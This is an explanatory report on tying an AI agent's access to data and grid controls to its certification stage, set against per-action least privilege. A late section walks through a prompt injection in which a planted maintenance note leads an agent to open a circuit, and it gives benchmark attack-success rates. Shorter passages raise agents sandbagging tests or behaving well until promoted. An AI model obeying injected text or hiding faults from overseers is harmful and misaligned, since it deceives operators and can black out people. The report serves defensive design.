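# Tiered access to data and critical infrastructure by AI system maturity: the case for and against stage-gated access

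## What it means to tie an AI system's access to its certified stage

Stage-gated access is a rule that an AI system may use more sensitive data or systems only after reaching a defined certification stage. A new system starts with open data, which anyone may use. After passing a first set of tests, it may read anonymised data, which consists of records about people with the identifying details removed or altered. It must pass further tests before it may reach privileged systems, such as grid controls, payment systems and administrator accounts, whose commands or contents can cause serious harm. These three classes are the access tiers. A certification stage is a level of tested and recorded trustworthiness that a named body has confirmed for one version of an AI system, and a gate is the set of tests, records and approvals between one stage and the next. A system that passes a gate is promoted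 to a stage with more access, and it can be demoted after an incident.

### An agent at an electricity distributor

A company that runs a local electricity network might use an AI agent, a program built on an AI model that can act by using other software, to prevent overloads on cold evenings. The agent can estimate demand in each district from weather forecasts and public grid maps. With anonymised smart-meter records, it could find the street where a transformer is likely to fail. If it could also send switching commands, it could move that street to a neighbouring circuit before the transformer fails. But a wrong command could black out a district or send current through a line that a repair crew believes is dead.

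Real energy data does not divide so neatly into tiers. *Securing Open Data in Energy* (2026), a consultation by Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, places data on a spectrum from closed to open. A single home's consumption pattern and the exact real-time operation of critical infrastructure are closed. Shared data goes to known partners through a trusted framework, and open data is available to everyone. Since 2023, British distributors have had to treat aggregated smart-meter data as "presumed open", which means they must publish it unless their review finds a risk they cannot reduce far enough. The agent could therefore read neighbourhood totals in Britain on its first day, and the middle tier would begin with household records with names removed.

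The boundary between open and shared data also moves. In May 2026, Ofgem proposed tightening the review of what companies publish, citing attacks on energy infrastructure (one in Berlin that January left 40,000 households without power for more than four days) and attackers' growing use of AI. It also cited aggregation risk, meaning that datasets that are harmless on their own can expose far more when combined. Ofgem expects the change to shift some data from open to shared. An agent with the lowest certificate could therefore lose access to a grid map it had used the year before, even though the agent had not changed.

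Official advice on the most privileged access is cautious. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, covers the computers that run physical plant. It advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to prefer designs that push data out of the control network over those that give an AI system a standing connection into it. It adds that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in this setting. Under that advice, the distributor's agent might see a copy of the grid's readings and recommend a switching operation, which an engineer would then carry out.

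### One request, step by step

Suppose the agent holds a certificate for the middle tier and requests last winter's anonymised meter records. It first has to prove its identity, typically by signing the request with a secret key whose public counterpart the data server has. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, separates this step from authorization, the decision about what the agent may do. A valid signature shows which agent sent the request but is no evidence that the agent behaves well.

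To tie access to an agent's certified stage, a server needs the agent's certificate, which must match the exact version now running. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, a technical proposal from 2026, checks this with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the underlying text changes. The checker recomputes the fingerprint of the agent's current skills and denies access if it differs from the one in the certificate. This check doesn't cover the agent's model or instructions. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a proposed grading scheme for agents, lists silent changes by the model's provider among the new kinds of failure that agents bring. A distributor that rents its model from a vendor could therefore keep passing the skills check while running a model that nobody had certified. A stage-gated scheme would need to fingerprint the model and its instructions too,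 or require the vendor to announce every change.

The server must also check that the certificate is still in force. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) tested this in a simulation of eight organisations whose agents deal with one another. The baseline system did not check dates, so attempts to use an expired certificate failed only when the AI model itself happened to refuse, which was 54% of the time. With a date check, every attempt failed.

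Stage-gated access takes its name from the next step, which compares the tier of the resource, *t*, with the highest tier that the certificate allows, *m*. Tier 1 is open, tier 2 is anonymised and tier 3 is privileged, and the rule is to deny access whenever *t* > *m*. The distributor's agent, which is certified up to tier 2, can therefore access the meter records, which are tier 2, but cannot issue a switching command, which is tier 3. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* includes this test as one line of its algorithm and also restricts delegation. When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's maximum tier may not exceed the first's, so the distributor's agent cannot reach the switches through an agent with a higher certification. The permitted depth of further delegation must also shrink at every step.

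Few designs seem to make this comparison. Some credential formats can already record a grade. For example, OIDC-A, which *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* discusses, defines a field for an agent's trust level. But no check in *ATI*'s own threat model reads such descriptive fields, so filling them in would not change its results. Engineers have worked out how to establish an agent's identity in much more detail than how to use its record in access decisions.

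If the request succeeds, the server logs it. In NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth and colleagues want each log entry to link the action to the agent's identity and back to a human authorization, and they ask how to make the logs tamper-proof. These questions remain open. According to the paper, NCCoE, a NIST centre, is still soliciting comments on the project, which will start with agents inside a single enterprise and address outside agents from untrusted sources later.

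Suppose the agent has since earned the top stage, and one of its switching commands cuts off a hospital. The certifying body needs a way to withdraw its access. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes signed certificates that an authority can suspend or revoke after a serious incident, a change in regulation or model drift (the loss of accuracy as conditions depart from the training data). Insurers, regulators and operators would all see the same published status. To move the agent to a lower stage, the authority would also have to issue a new certificate with a lower maximum.

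Withdrawing an AI system's access works only if the revocation takes effect before the system can do harm. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) proposes a design in which the component that executes commands checks the revocation status immediately before acting and refuses every high-consequence action if it cannot get a current answer. This is safer if the agent has been compromised, but it can cause problems on a power grid. A storm that brings down power lines may well cut communications too, and the agent would then lose its switching rights when they were most useful. CISA's advice to keep a fallback to manual or conventional control covers this case, provided that the distributor still employs people who can use it.

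### Maturity is not capability, autonomy or risk

The comparison depends on *m*, which should measure maturity, meaning how well the system's reliability, security and conduct have been demonstrated. Capability, or what the system can do, is a different property. A model may forecast demand better than any engineer and still run without a limit on its loops or leave no record of its actions.

AgentStripes is meant to measure maturity alone. Naik and colleagues place one released version of an agent on a scale from 0 to 7 stripes. They rate 40 safeguards, such as "a run cannot continue without limit", from 0 to 3, and separately grade the evidence for each rating, from documentation alone up to independent testing. Code and documents can earn an agent at most two stripes, and anything higher requires evidence that the safety behaviours worked in actual runs. When the team applied the scale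 to 30 public agent projects using only code and documents, 17 got one stripe, one got two, and 12 got no level because the language models judging them had not seen the files they needed.

Those figures reflect missing evidence more than bad engineering, as Naik and colleagues stress. The repeat ratings are more relevant to gating access. The judges reached the same level for 27 of 30 projects when they saw the same evidence again, but for only 11 of 22 when they saw a different selection. The scale is new, and its makers do not call it validated. But a certificate would be a poor basis for granting control of a substation if its grade depended this heavily on which files the assessor opened.

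Autonomy, meaning how far a system acts without a person, is easy to confuse with maturity because ladders tend to combine them. *CAGE-1* (2026), a research proposal for companies, has five readiness levels. An agent at level 0 stays in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, with no sensitive data. At level 1 it may retrieve and summarise approved information, at level 2 prepare actions for a person to approve, and at level 3 take limited actions by itself. Level 4 covers whole approved workflows under continuous monitoring. This is close to a stage-gated ladder, but most of the levels concern human approval and few concern what the agent can see. Access and autonomy can be set separately. The distributor could let an agent read live grid data but only make suggestions, or let it work unsupervised all night with access only to weather reports.

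An AI system's risk class depends on its use. The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for riskier applications, and *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the Act's definition of risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity (Springlex, 2024). An agent that protects the network by switching circuits would probably be in this category on its first day and still be there after ten faultless years, even though it had matured.

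Capability still matters to access because a more capable system can do both more good and more harm with the same data. Given the meter records, a weak agent can compute averages, while a strong one can spot a failing transformer and may be able to use the same skill to work out which household a record belongs to (re-identification). Ofgem sees the same effect in open data, where machine learning makes combined datasets more useful to planners but also more revealing to saboteurs. Broad access is not safe just because a model is mediocre. Kumar's article for privacy professionals, *The FRIA is coming*, argues that the permissions on an AI system's connections often matter more than the model's architecture, since even the most sophisticated model cannot retrieve data it cannot reach, while an ordinary one with broad access to a company's files can do real damage to confidentiality.

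### Who may use a system, and what it may reach

Unlike stage-gated access, which limits what an AI system may reach, "tiered access to AI" commonly refers to rules about which people may use a powerful AI system. Toh and Jain (2026) give a full version of those rules in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Anyone could use systems for learning, even anonymously. Systems for exploration would require registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use full-scale frontier AI, and every use would be recorded.

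One proposal scores each system on four axes: capability, autonomy, the consequences of its domain, and its intended use combined with its demonstrated safety. The system's tier is the highest that any axis indicates, T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S). A modest model built to control critical infrastructure can therefore be in the top tier because of its domain alone.

Toh and Jain's tiers share some vocabulary with stage-gated access but work in the opposite direction. Fewer people may use a system in a higher tier, whereas a system at a higher certified stage may access more data and infrastructure. Their model would determine whether the distributor can obtain a frontier system, but it has no rule for whether that system, once installed, may read meter records or operate a switch. Like stage-gated access, it takes into account a system's incident history and safety evaluation results. A system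 that has not yet shown the required safety gets the narrowest access within its tier or a provisional place in the next tier up.

### Whether anyone runs such a scheme

No government or standards body appears to tie access to open data, anonymised data and privileged systems to a single sequence of certificates. Russia came nearest, for a few months, with a draft law in spring 2026. According to Soloviova (2026), *Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation*, it would have limited state information systems and critical infrastructure to models from a register of trusted AI. Infrastructure operators would have had to keep an incident log and disconnect a system at once if it threatened harm. Federal security bodies would have verified the trusted models, according to Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework*. A May version also let domestic models train on state data after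 approval by the security service FSB and the technical security agency FSTEC, according to www1.ru (2026), relaying the newspaper Kommersant. The bill therefore controlled access to both data and infrastructure, but through separate approvals, and the data was for training rather than day-to-day work.

The government cut the bill from 21 articles to 13 and dropped the trusted category, according to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026). Denuo (2026), a law firm, confirms that the text the State Duma adopted on 8 July has no "trusted models". The remaining categories are "sovereign" and "national" models. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) lists the criteria as a Russian developer, data centres in Russia under Russian ownership, and compliance with Russian law and traditional values. The government may reserve certain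 uses for such models, although none of the listed criteria tests how reliably a model works.

China's guidelines on AI agents, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, sort agents by application and potential impact. Agents in sensitive sectors are subject to filing, testing and product recalls. The guidelines also call for third-party certification and published reports on agents' maturity, but the certificates are meant to help users choose a product, and the reports to support research and deployment.

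South Korea's National Network Security Framework grades government work data as confidential, sensitive or open and sets controls for each grade, Son reports for Digital Today. Officials on a sensitive-grade network can now use outside services such as ChatGPT, which the old rules blocked completely. Paek explains in *The Evolution of Security* that the browser runs in an isolated environment and only an image of the screen reaches the official's computer. The protection comes from this isolation, regardless of the chatbot's merits.

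No complete scheme is in operation, and the dispute is over whether to build one. Supporters hold that an AI system should earn access in stages, as the Agentic Trust Framework proposes. Others would limit each action whatever the system's grade, on the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its present task needs. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) bars agents from authorising their own high-risk operations "regardless of their functional correctness history". Prompt injection, in which hostile instructions are hidden in what an agent reads, is a large part of the case for this position. A third camp objects to making access depend on certificates at all. The three camps disagree about what the United States military's graded computers achieved, how far a clean record at one stage justifies moving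 to the next, whether anonymised data stays anonymous when a capable system can analyse it, and whether developers, or the AI systems themselves, can game the tests.

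## The case for access earned in stages

Supporters of staged access often compare an AI agent to a new employee, who gets more responsibility as colleagues see how the work turns out. Josh Woodruff, a security executive, builds on that comparison in the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), a set of rules for companies that deploy agents. Its levels are Intern, Junior, Senior and Principal, and an agent has to earn each promotion through demonstrated behaviour. The United States military applied a similar idea to computers from 1983, grading them by how far it could trust them under a standard nicknamed the Orange Book. The case for applying it to AI starts from expected harm, but also depends on what each stage reveals, what developers gain from passing, and how easily an owner can take access back.

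### Limiting harm while little is known

When a company first installs an AI system, nobody knows whether that system is dangerous. Suppose that 10% of new systems are, and that a dangerous system does harm of 1 with access to the lowest tier and 100 with access to the top tier. The unit might be a million pounds. If every system goes straight to the top tier, the expected harm per system is

0.10 × 100 = 10

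Now suppose that every system starts in the lowest tier, and that 80% of the dangerous ones misbehave there and go no further. All the dangerous systems do their small harm, which costs 0.10 × 1 = 0.1 per system. A fifth of them, or 2% of all systems, reach the top tier and do the large harm as well. The total is

0.1 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.1

Starting low has removed 79% of the expected harm.

More generally, let *p* be the share of systems that are dangerous, *h* and *H* the harm they do in the low and top tiers, and *d* the share of dangerous systems that the low stage exposes. The expected harm is *pH* under open access and *p*[*h* + (1 − *d*)*H*] under staged access, so staging does less harm whenever *d* is greater than *h*/*H*. In the example that threshold is 1%. A low stage can therefore be worth having even if it detects few dangerous systems, as long as the top tier is far more dangerous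 than the bottom one. Switching commands on a power grid are a good example of such a top tier. Household meter records are less suitable for the low tier, because nobody can recall them after a leak. If harm at the lower stage were 30 instead of 1, the stage would have to expose more than 30% of the dangerous systems to reduce overall harm.

Staging saves 7.9 per system here, but it also delays useful work in the top tier by the nine systems in ten that are harmless. If the delay loses more than about 8.8 in benefits per harmless system, open access is the better choice.

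The result depends most on the assumption that dangerous systems misbehave early. If none did, the harm under staged access would be 10.1, slightly more than under open access, because the systems would do the small harm first and the large harm later. Faults that appear only once a system has switching commands would have this effect, as would a system that behaves well until promotion. The 80% figure is invented, and anyone defending a real scheme would need to measure the actual share.

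Governments have accepted the advice to start agents with limited access. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They recommend agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. On the page announcing the guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally. These recommendations leave open how an agent could qualify for greater access, such as to the controls of a substation.

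### What each stage reveals

Of 100 new systems in the example, 90 are harmless and 10 are dangerous. The low stage leaves the 90 harmless systems and two dangerous ones, so the chance that a candidate for promotion is dangerous falls from 10% to 2.2%. A middle tier, with harm of 10 and the same 80% rate of exposure, would reduce the dangerous systems that reach the top to 0.4% of the original group. Total expected harm would be 0.1 + 0.02 × 10 + 0.004 × 100 = 0.7. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because a dangerous system that gets past one stage is likely to be harder than average to catch at the next.

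The evidence is worth most when the work at one stage resembles the work at the next. Engineers who watch an agent summarise weather forecasts learn little about how it would operate switches. If it spends a month recommending switching operations, which engineers carry out or reject, they have a record of the same decisions that it would later make alone. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a proposed framework for agents under human direction, therefore grants autonomy skill by skill. The distributor's agent could issue forecasts unsupervised and still need approval for every switch. Each promotion takes evidence of competence at that skill and a recorded human authorisation, and the agent cannot promote itself. (The first step up from observing needs only the authorisation, after a set number of sessions.)

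A good record is weaker evidence that an agent will resist attacks. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, point out that competence shows whether an agent is likely to use its authority effectively, but doesn't establish that it resists prompt injection. The test results and histories that count in an agent's favour also often come from its own session, which gives the agent some control over its privileges.

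Zhang and Zhang still allow agents to earn authority, but only below "a bound that no performance can move". When a user authorises an agent, the user fixes a ceiling *B*, which is the set of effects the agent may ever have under that grant. At any later time *t*, the software may propose a wider or narrower set, *P*<sub>prop</sub>, and the agent's active authority is whatever the two sets share:

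*P<sub>t</sub>* = *P*<sub>prop</sub> ∩ *B*

The distributor might set a ceiling that allows an agent to operate switches in two districts, but at first activate only the right to read their loads. If the agent built a good record, the distributor could activate the right to switch in those two districts, but adding a third would always require a new grant. Zhang and Zhang prove that no change in the agent can extend its effects beyond the ceiling, provided that a monitor outside the agent's control checks every protected action and that no action does more than the monitor can see in the request. An agent that delegates work must also stay within the ceiling.

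An owner can use evidence that the agent could have produced itself to adjust the agent's authority below the ceiling *B*, but the security guarantee is still only *B*. A tighter guarantee requires evidence the agent cannot produce, such as an independent evaluator's result or a fresh human signature. So a distributor that relies on its agent's own logs should set the ceiling as if an attacker might one day use all the authority it allows.

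### A return on safety work

Testing, logging and security work cost money, and customers often can't tell whether a developer has done them. Stage-gated access gives developers a financial reason to do this work. If a contract that requires top-tier access is worth £5 million, and better safety work raises the chance of certification from 40% to 70%, that work is worth up to £1.5 million to the developer (0.3 × £5 million).

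Without a gate, market pressure may reward safety or discourage it. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, note that robot makers with the strongest safety protocols might win customers, as Apple has with privacy, but that competition could also push firms to ship quickly and resist oversight. They want national bodies to require AI-driven robots to pass safety evaluations before deployment, with tougher tests for an autonomous limousine than for a children's toy. A firm that skipped the safety work could not legally deploy its robots. Policymakers could then restrict each robot by law to the settings its maker designed it for.

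Public purchasing can have a similar effect without a general ban, because it can give developers a commercial reason to let auditors in. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes making independent audits of leading AI developers part of government procurement, with especially strong requirements for uses such as health and defence. It also proposes that governments require explicit insurance for AI risks in their contracts.

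These rewards go to developers that pass, and some may find passing cheaper than making their systems safer. The comparison with employees also fails on incentives. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) observes that software agents do not respond to career or reputational incentives, or face penalties, as human decision makers do. A trainee may take care because their job depends on it. The prospect of promotion gives an agent's developer a similar reason, but it should have no such effect on the agent. An agent that did want promotion would be more worrying, since it would have a reason to hide its faults.

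### Taking access back

Access tends to stay in place once granted. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at installation. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and inherits the agent's privileges. The attacker can then modify contracts and approve payments without triggering alerts, and the logs look legitimate because the actions carry a trusted agent's identity. Under a stage-gated scheme, the company would have regular occasions to review the agent's access and could move it to a lower stage instead of removing its access entirely.

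Withdrawing access reduces harm only when the harm builds up over time. If a dangerous system in the top tier would cause a harm of 100 through ten equal incidents, and the owner removes it after the first, the expected loss under staged access is 0.1 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.3. Under open access with the same rule, it is 0.10 × 10 = 1, so quick withdrawal narrows the gap from 7.9 to 0.7. If all the harm comes in one blackout, withdrawal prevents none of it, and only the low stage can reduce the expected loss.

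Demotion should be easier than promotion, because a mistaken demotion usually causes some delay, while a mistaken promotion could do much more harm. In *The Digital Apprentice*, for example, the software returns a skill to a lower level as soon as quality drops, without waiting for a person.

Access may also need to lapse when nothing has gone wrong. Zhang and Zhang give every grant a "transition envelope", a list of the changes under which it remains valid. If the agent changes in a way not on the list, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if everything the agent requests is within its ceiling. For example, a coding agent with permission to diagnose a failed test might later save untrusted text from a tool as a permanent rule, or hand the next phase to another agent that will release the software. The user evaluated neither arrangement. The task can also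 change while the agent stays the same, for example from editing code to deploying it.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) gives certificates a narrower role. Under its proposal, an active safety certification or a good reputation score can earn an agent standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse. Permissions in critical infrastructure and healthcare must instead adapt to the risk, and all permissions need continuous validation and automatic revocation. A certificate could therefore let the distributor's agent keep a standing right to read weather data, but would not by itself give it a standing right to operate switches.

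### The Agentic Trust Framework in full

Woodruff's framework turns these ideas into a series of promotions. An Intern system can read data and report on it but cannot change anything. To become a Junior, it must pass five gates covering performance, security, business value, the incident record and sign-off by named people. Each later promotion requires passing a stricter version of the same five gates.

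| | To become a Junior | To become a Senior | To become a Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent may then do | Recommend actions; a person approves each one | Act within set limits and notify people afterwards | Act alone within one domain and escalate unusual cases |
| Minimum time at the previous level | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Accuracy | No threshold | Above 95% | Above 99% |
| Availability | Above 99% | Above 99.5% | Above 99.9% |
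| Security checks | Vulnerability assessment, configuration audit | The same, plus penetration testing | The same, plus adversarial testing |
| Business value | Success measures, a baseline, stakeholder approval | The same, plus a calculated return on investment | As for a Senior |
| Critical incidents | None | None | None |
| Sign-off | Technical and business owners | The same, plus the security team | The same, plus a risk committee |

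A Principal automatically loses its level after any significant incident. The framework also calls for a circuit breaker that halts an agent after repeated failures, and for a manual kill switch that works in under a second.

An agent can therefore climb from reading to acting alone in 14 weeks. The accuracy thresholds are loose for dangerous work. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a week could get nine wrong every week and still exceed 99% accuracy. For an agent that operates switches, the rule against critical incidents would matter much more than these thresholds. The order of the security checks is also odd, because a Senior agent may act without prior approval and use credentials, but the framework requires adversarial testing only for promotion to Principal.

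Woodruff describes the 95% threshold as accuracy in the table of gates, but in the description of the Junior level it is the share of recommendations that people accept. These measures can differ a great deal, because a tired engineer who approves everything produces an acceptance rate of 100%, however bad the recommendations are. The framework lists approval fatigue as a main risk at the Junior level, yet this fatigue would raise the score used for promotion.

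Like CAGE-1's readiness levels, these mostly govern what an agent may do, not what it may see. An Intern can read any source that its owner has authorised, and its suggested jobs include monitoring security logs, which are not open data. Woodruff rates Interns as the lowest risk but acknowledges that they could disclose information. A separate control requires a list of permitted resources for each agent. To turn the framework into stage-gated access, a distributor would have to write the data tiers into that list, so that an Intern could read public grid maps but not household records.

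The Cloud Security Alliance publication includes one example of the framework in use, Woodruff's own account of an unnamed healthcare IT team. After an automated workflow with too many privileges nearly caused an incident, the team installed an agent as an Intern. For two weeks it could only read operational data, summarise it and flag possible problems, and staff reviewed everything it produced. The team then promoted it to Junior and measured its recommendations for four weeks. Woodruff reports that people approved more than 95% of them unchanged by the end of the first month, and that work went faster. The account ends with a person still approving every action, so it doesn't test either of the promotions that let an agent act without prior approval. It also gives no incident counts. Woodruff runs MassiveScale.AI, which sells help with adopting the framework.

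Outside sources describe software built for the framework. In *Implementing the Agentic Trust Framework*, Gopal Yami says the framework came as documentation with no running code and describes building an implementation. Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) compares the company's Agent Governance Toolkit with the framework's 25 requirements, with the Senior level as the target. It reports that the toolkit fully meets 18 requirements and partly meets seven, although its item-by-item list marks only six as partial. Microsoft describes the assessment as an internal exercise, not a certification or audit.

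Two of the gaps Microsoft found directly concern promotion and demotion. The toolkit keeps its baselines of an agent's normal behaviour only in memory, so a company that wanted to compare an agent's eighth week with its first would have to store them itself. The toolkit can demote an agent in several ways but has no single controller to coordinate them, so the owner would have to make sure that an agent demoted in one part of the software did not keep its privileges in another.

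Some companies run this software. Microsoft's *Adopters* lists two internal Microsoft platforms that have used it in production since March and April 2026, for purposes such as policy enforcement and incident management. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) integrated the framework into the alliance's wider governance model. None of these sources reports how agents performed after promotion to Senior or Principal, so the evidence of use mainly concerns the controls and hardly covers promotion between levels.

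### Autonomy certificates

Under the framework, the company that runs the agent decides whether to promote it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes that a third party handle certification, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a commercial firm. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At level 1, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request. At level 5, the user can only watch the agent and switch it off in an emergency.

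To get an autonomy certificate, a developer submits a working copy of the agent and an autonomy case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the agent operates at a given level of autonomy and no higher. It resembles a safety case, which engineers use to show that a system is safe in a particular setting. The certifying body then runs its own private tests. If the results support the case, it issues a certificate for that level, which other developers and agents can read; otherwise, the developer has to revise the agent or the case.

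The certificate sets a maximum level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice that developers can keep low even for a very capable agent, so a level 2 certificate is no worse than a level 4 certificate. This makes the levels awkward as stages of promotion, but they might be useful as a condition of access. A grid operator could give control of its switches only to agents certified at level 3 or below, on the grounds that such an agent will consult an engineer before it acts. Feng and colleagues similarly suggest that a developer could cite a level 3 certificate as part of the argument that an agent is safe in a high-stakes setting. The privileged tier would then require less autonomy, whereas the Agentic Trust Framework grants more autonomy to agents that have earned more trust.

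There is less agreement on how to test for a level. Feng and colleagues propose an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it scores below a chosen threshold, a user offers approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent passes. The help it needed determines its level. An agent designed to wait for approval would fail the first round, as intended, but so would an agent that was bad at the tasks. A better model could raise the second agent's level even if its developer had not changed how it was meant to behave. The procedure is also slow, since it takes five rounds to place an agent at level 1, although testers can save time by starting at the level they expect.

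A certificate covers one set of technical specifications, including the model, prompts and tools, and one operating environment. The developer must renew it if either changes. Feng and colleagues give the example of a new tool that can manipulate a database. Minor updates get a quicker review. This rule complicates staged access, because promotion changes the agent's tools and setting. When the distributor's agent gains switching commands, its old certificate no longer covers it. The certifier would need to test the agent with those commands before promotion, probably on a simulated grid, and could not rely only on its record with meter data.

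### How much to trust the auditor

Two auditors can certify the same claim on very different evidence. One might have tested a system for three weeks over the internet, while the other spent years inside the developer with access to everything. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this difference. The levels grade how far others can rely on an audit's conclusions, so an audit could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

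| Level | Auditor's access | Duration | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | The system through its API, with some internal information | Weeks to a few months | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the system's internals, company documents, staff interviews | Months at least | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
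| AAL-3, high | All models, and authority to examine any concern | Several years | Compromised monitoring, collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Full access for several independent teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Continuous | Evasion techniques that nobody has anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced systems. In January 2026, they judged AAL-1 immediately achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. At the time, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might be achievable in early 2027 if significant investment began soon.

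A stage-gated scheme could require a higher level at each gate, though the levels themselves do not grant access. An AAL-1 audit might be enough for anonymised data, but it would be a weak basis for handing over grid controls, since the auditor at that level takes the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, auditors check that the model they examined is the one the company deploys, and they look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests. Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical party would not rely even on AAL-3 in very high-stakes situations.

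Audit results can also go out of date within days or weeks, as companies adjust their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list its assumptions and to expire automatically when an important one no longer holds. A certificate based on that finding would then have to expire too, and the agent would lose any access that depended on the certificate.

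The cost of audits limits who could take part. An AAL-1 audit would cost a small developer 30% to 60% of a $1 million contract. Large model developers could spread the expense over many customers, but their audits would cover the company and its models, not the prompts, tools and permissions that a distributor adds to build its own agent. Someone would still have to test that agent, probably at the distributor's expense.

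## The case for limiting each action instead of grading the system

Many security engineers would decide access one request at a time, according to the task, the data involved and the harm the action could do, rather than certify a whole system. They think no grade makes a system safe to trust in general, because an agent that passed every test last month can still make a mistake today or fall under an attacker's control.

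### Least privilege and zero trust

The idea is much older than AI agents. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of design principles for secure computers that included least privilege and complete mediation. Under least privilege, a program has only the access its job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Neither principle depends on a program's record. A payroll program that has run for twenty years without a fault still gets no access to medical files, because it doesn't need them to print payslips.

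Zero trust applies similar thinking to networks. Companies used to trust most devices inside their own network, so an intruder who got past the outer defences could often move around freely. John Kindervag developed an approach that doesn't assume devices inside the network can be trusted, and NIST codified it in a standard, SP 800-207. A service called a policy decision point judges each request, and permission to use one resource does not extend to others.

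OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewal would legally commit the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. OpenAI would therefore limit the agent's authority to handling routine invoices and require separate approval for any new commitment.

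OpenAI also suggests that companies work out an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required. For the electricity distributor, that could be cutting power to one street or a whole district. The extent depends on which commands the grid controller accepts without an engineer's approval, not on the agent's grade.

### From a maintenance note to a switching command

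Prompt injection shows why a grade may not be enough. Suppose the distributor's agent has earned the top stage and may operate switches. Contractors type notes into a shared maintenance log. An attacker who has stolen one contractor's password adds a note containing what looks like an instruction to open a particular circuit.

On a cold evening, the agent looks for spare capacity near an overloaded transformer and retrieves recent notes about the equipment around it. The software adds those notes to the model's context, the text the model works from, alongside the engineer's instructions. The model receives both as text and has no reliable way to tell which part it should follow. If the attack succeeds, the model treats the attacker's sentence as an instruction, and the agent sends a command to open the circuit.

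The grid controller then runs the checks of a stage-gated scheme. The signature is genuine, the fingerprint matches the certified version, and the certificate is in force and covers tier 3 commands. Every check passes because the attacker has changed neither the agent nor its credentials. A controller that also compared the command with the evening's task could detect that the circuit was unrelated to the task and refuse the command.

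This also weakens the calculation in favour of starting systems with low access, which depended on the early stages exposing dangerous systems. An agent vulnerable to prompt injection may be harmless until it reads a note containing malicious instructions, so a trial period in which nobody attacks it gives very little information about what will happen when somebody does.

The best models now resist most known attacks. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, made up of attacks that had worked in public competitions. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Claude Fable 5.1 in one attempt and a 1.0% chance within 15. For other developers' models, the chance within 15 attempts was 9.2% against the most resistant and between 24% and 53% against most.

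Anthropic points out that a fixed list of attacks can give false comfort because real attackers adapt. Gray Swan therefore also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer Claude models. The table shows the results with the models' extended reasoning on. Probes are filters that check what the agent reads for hidden instructions.

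| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

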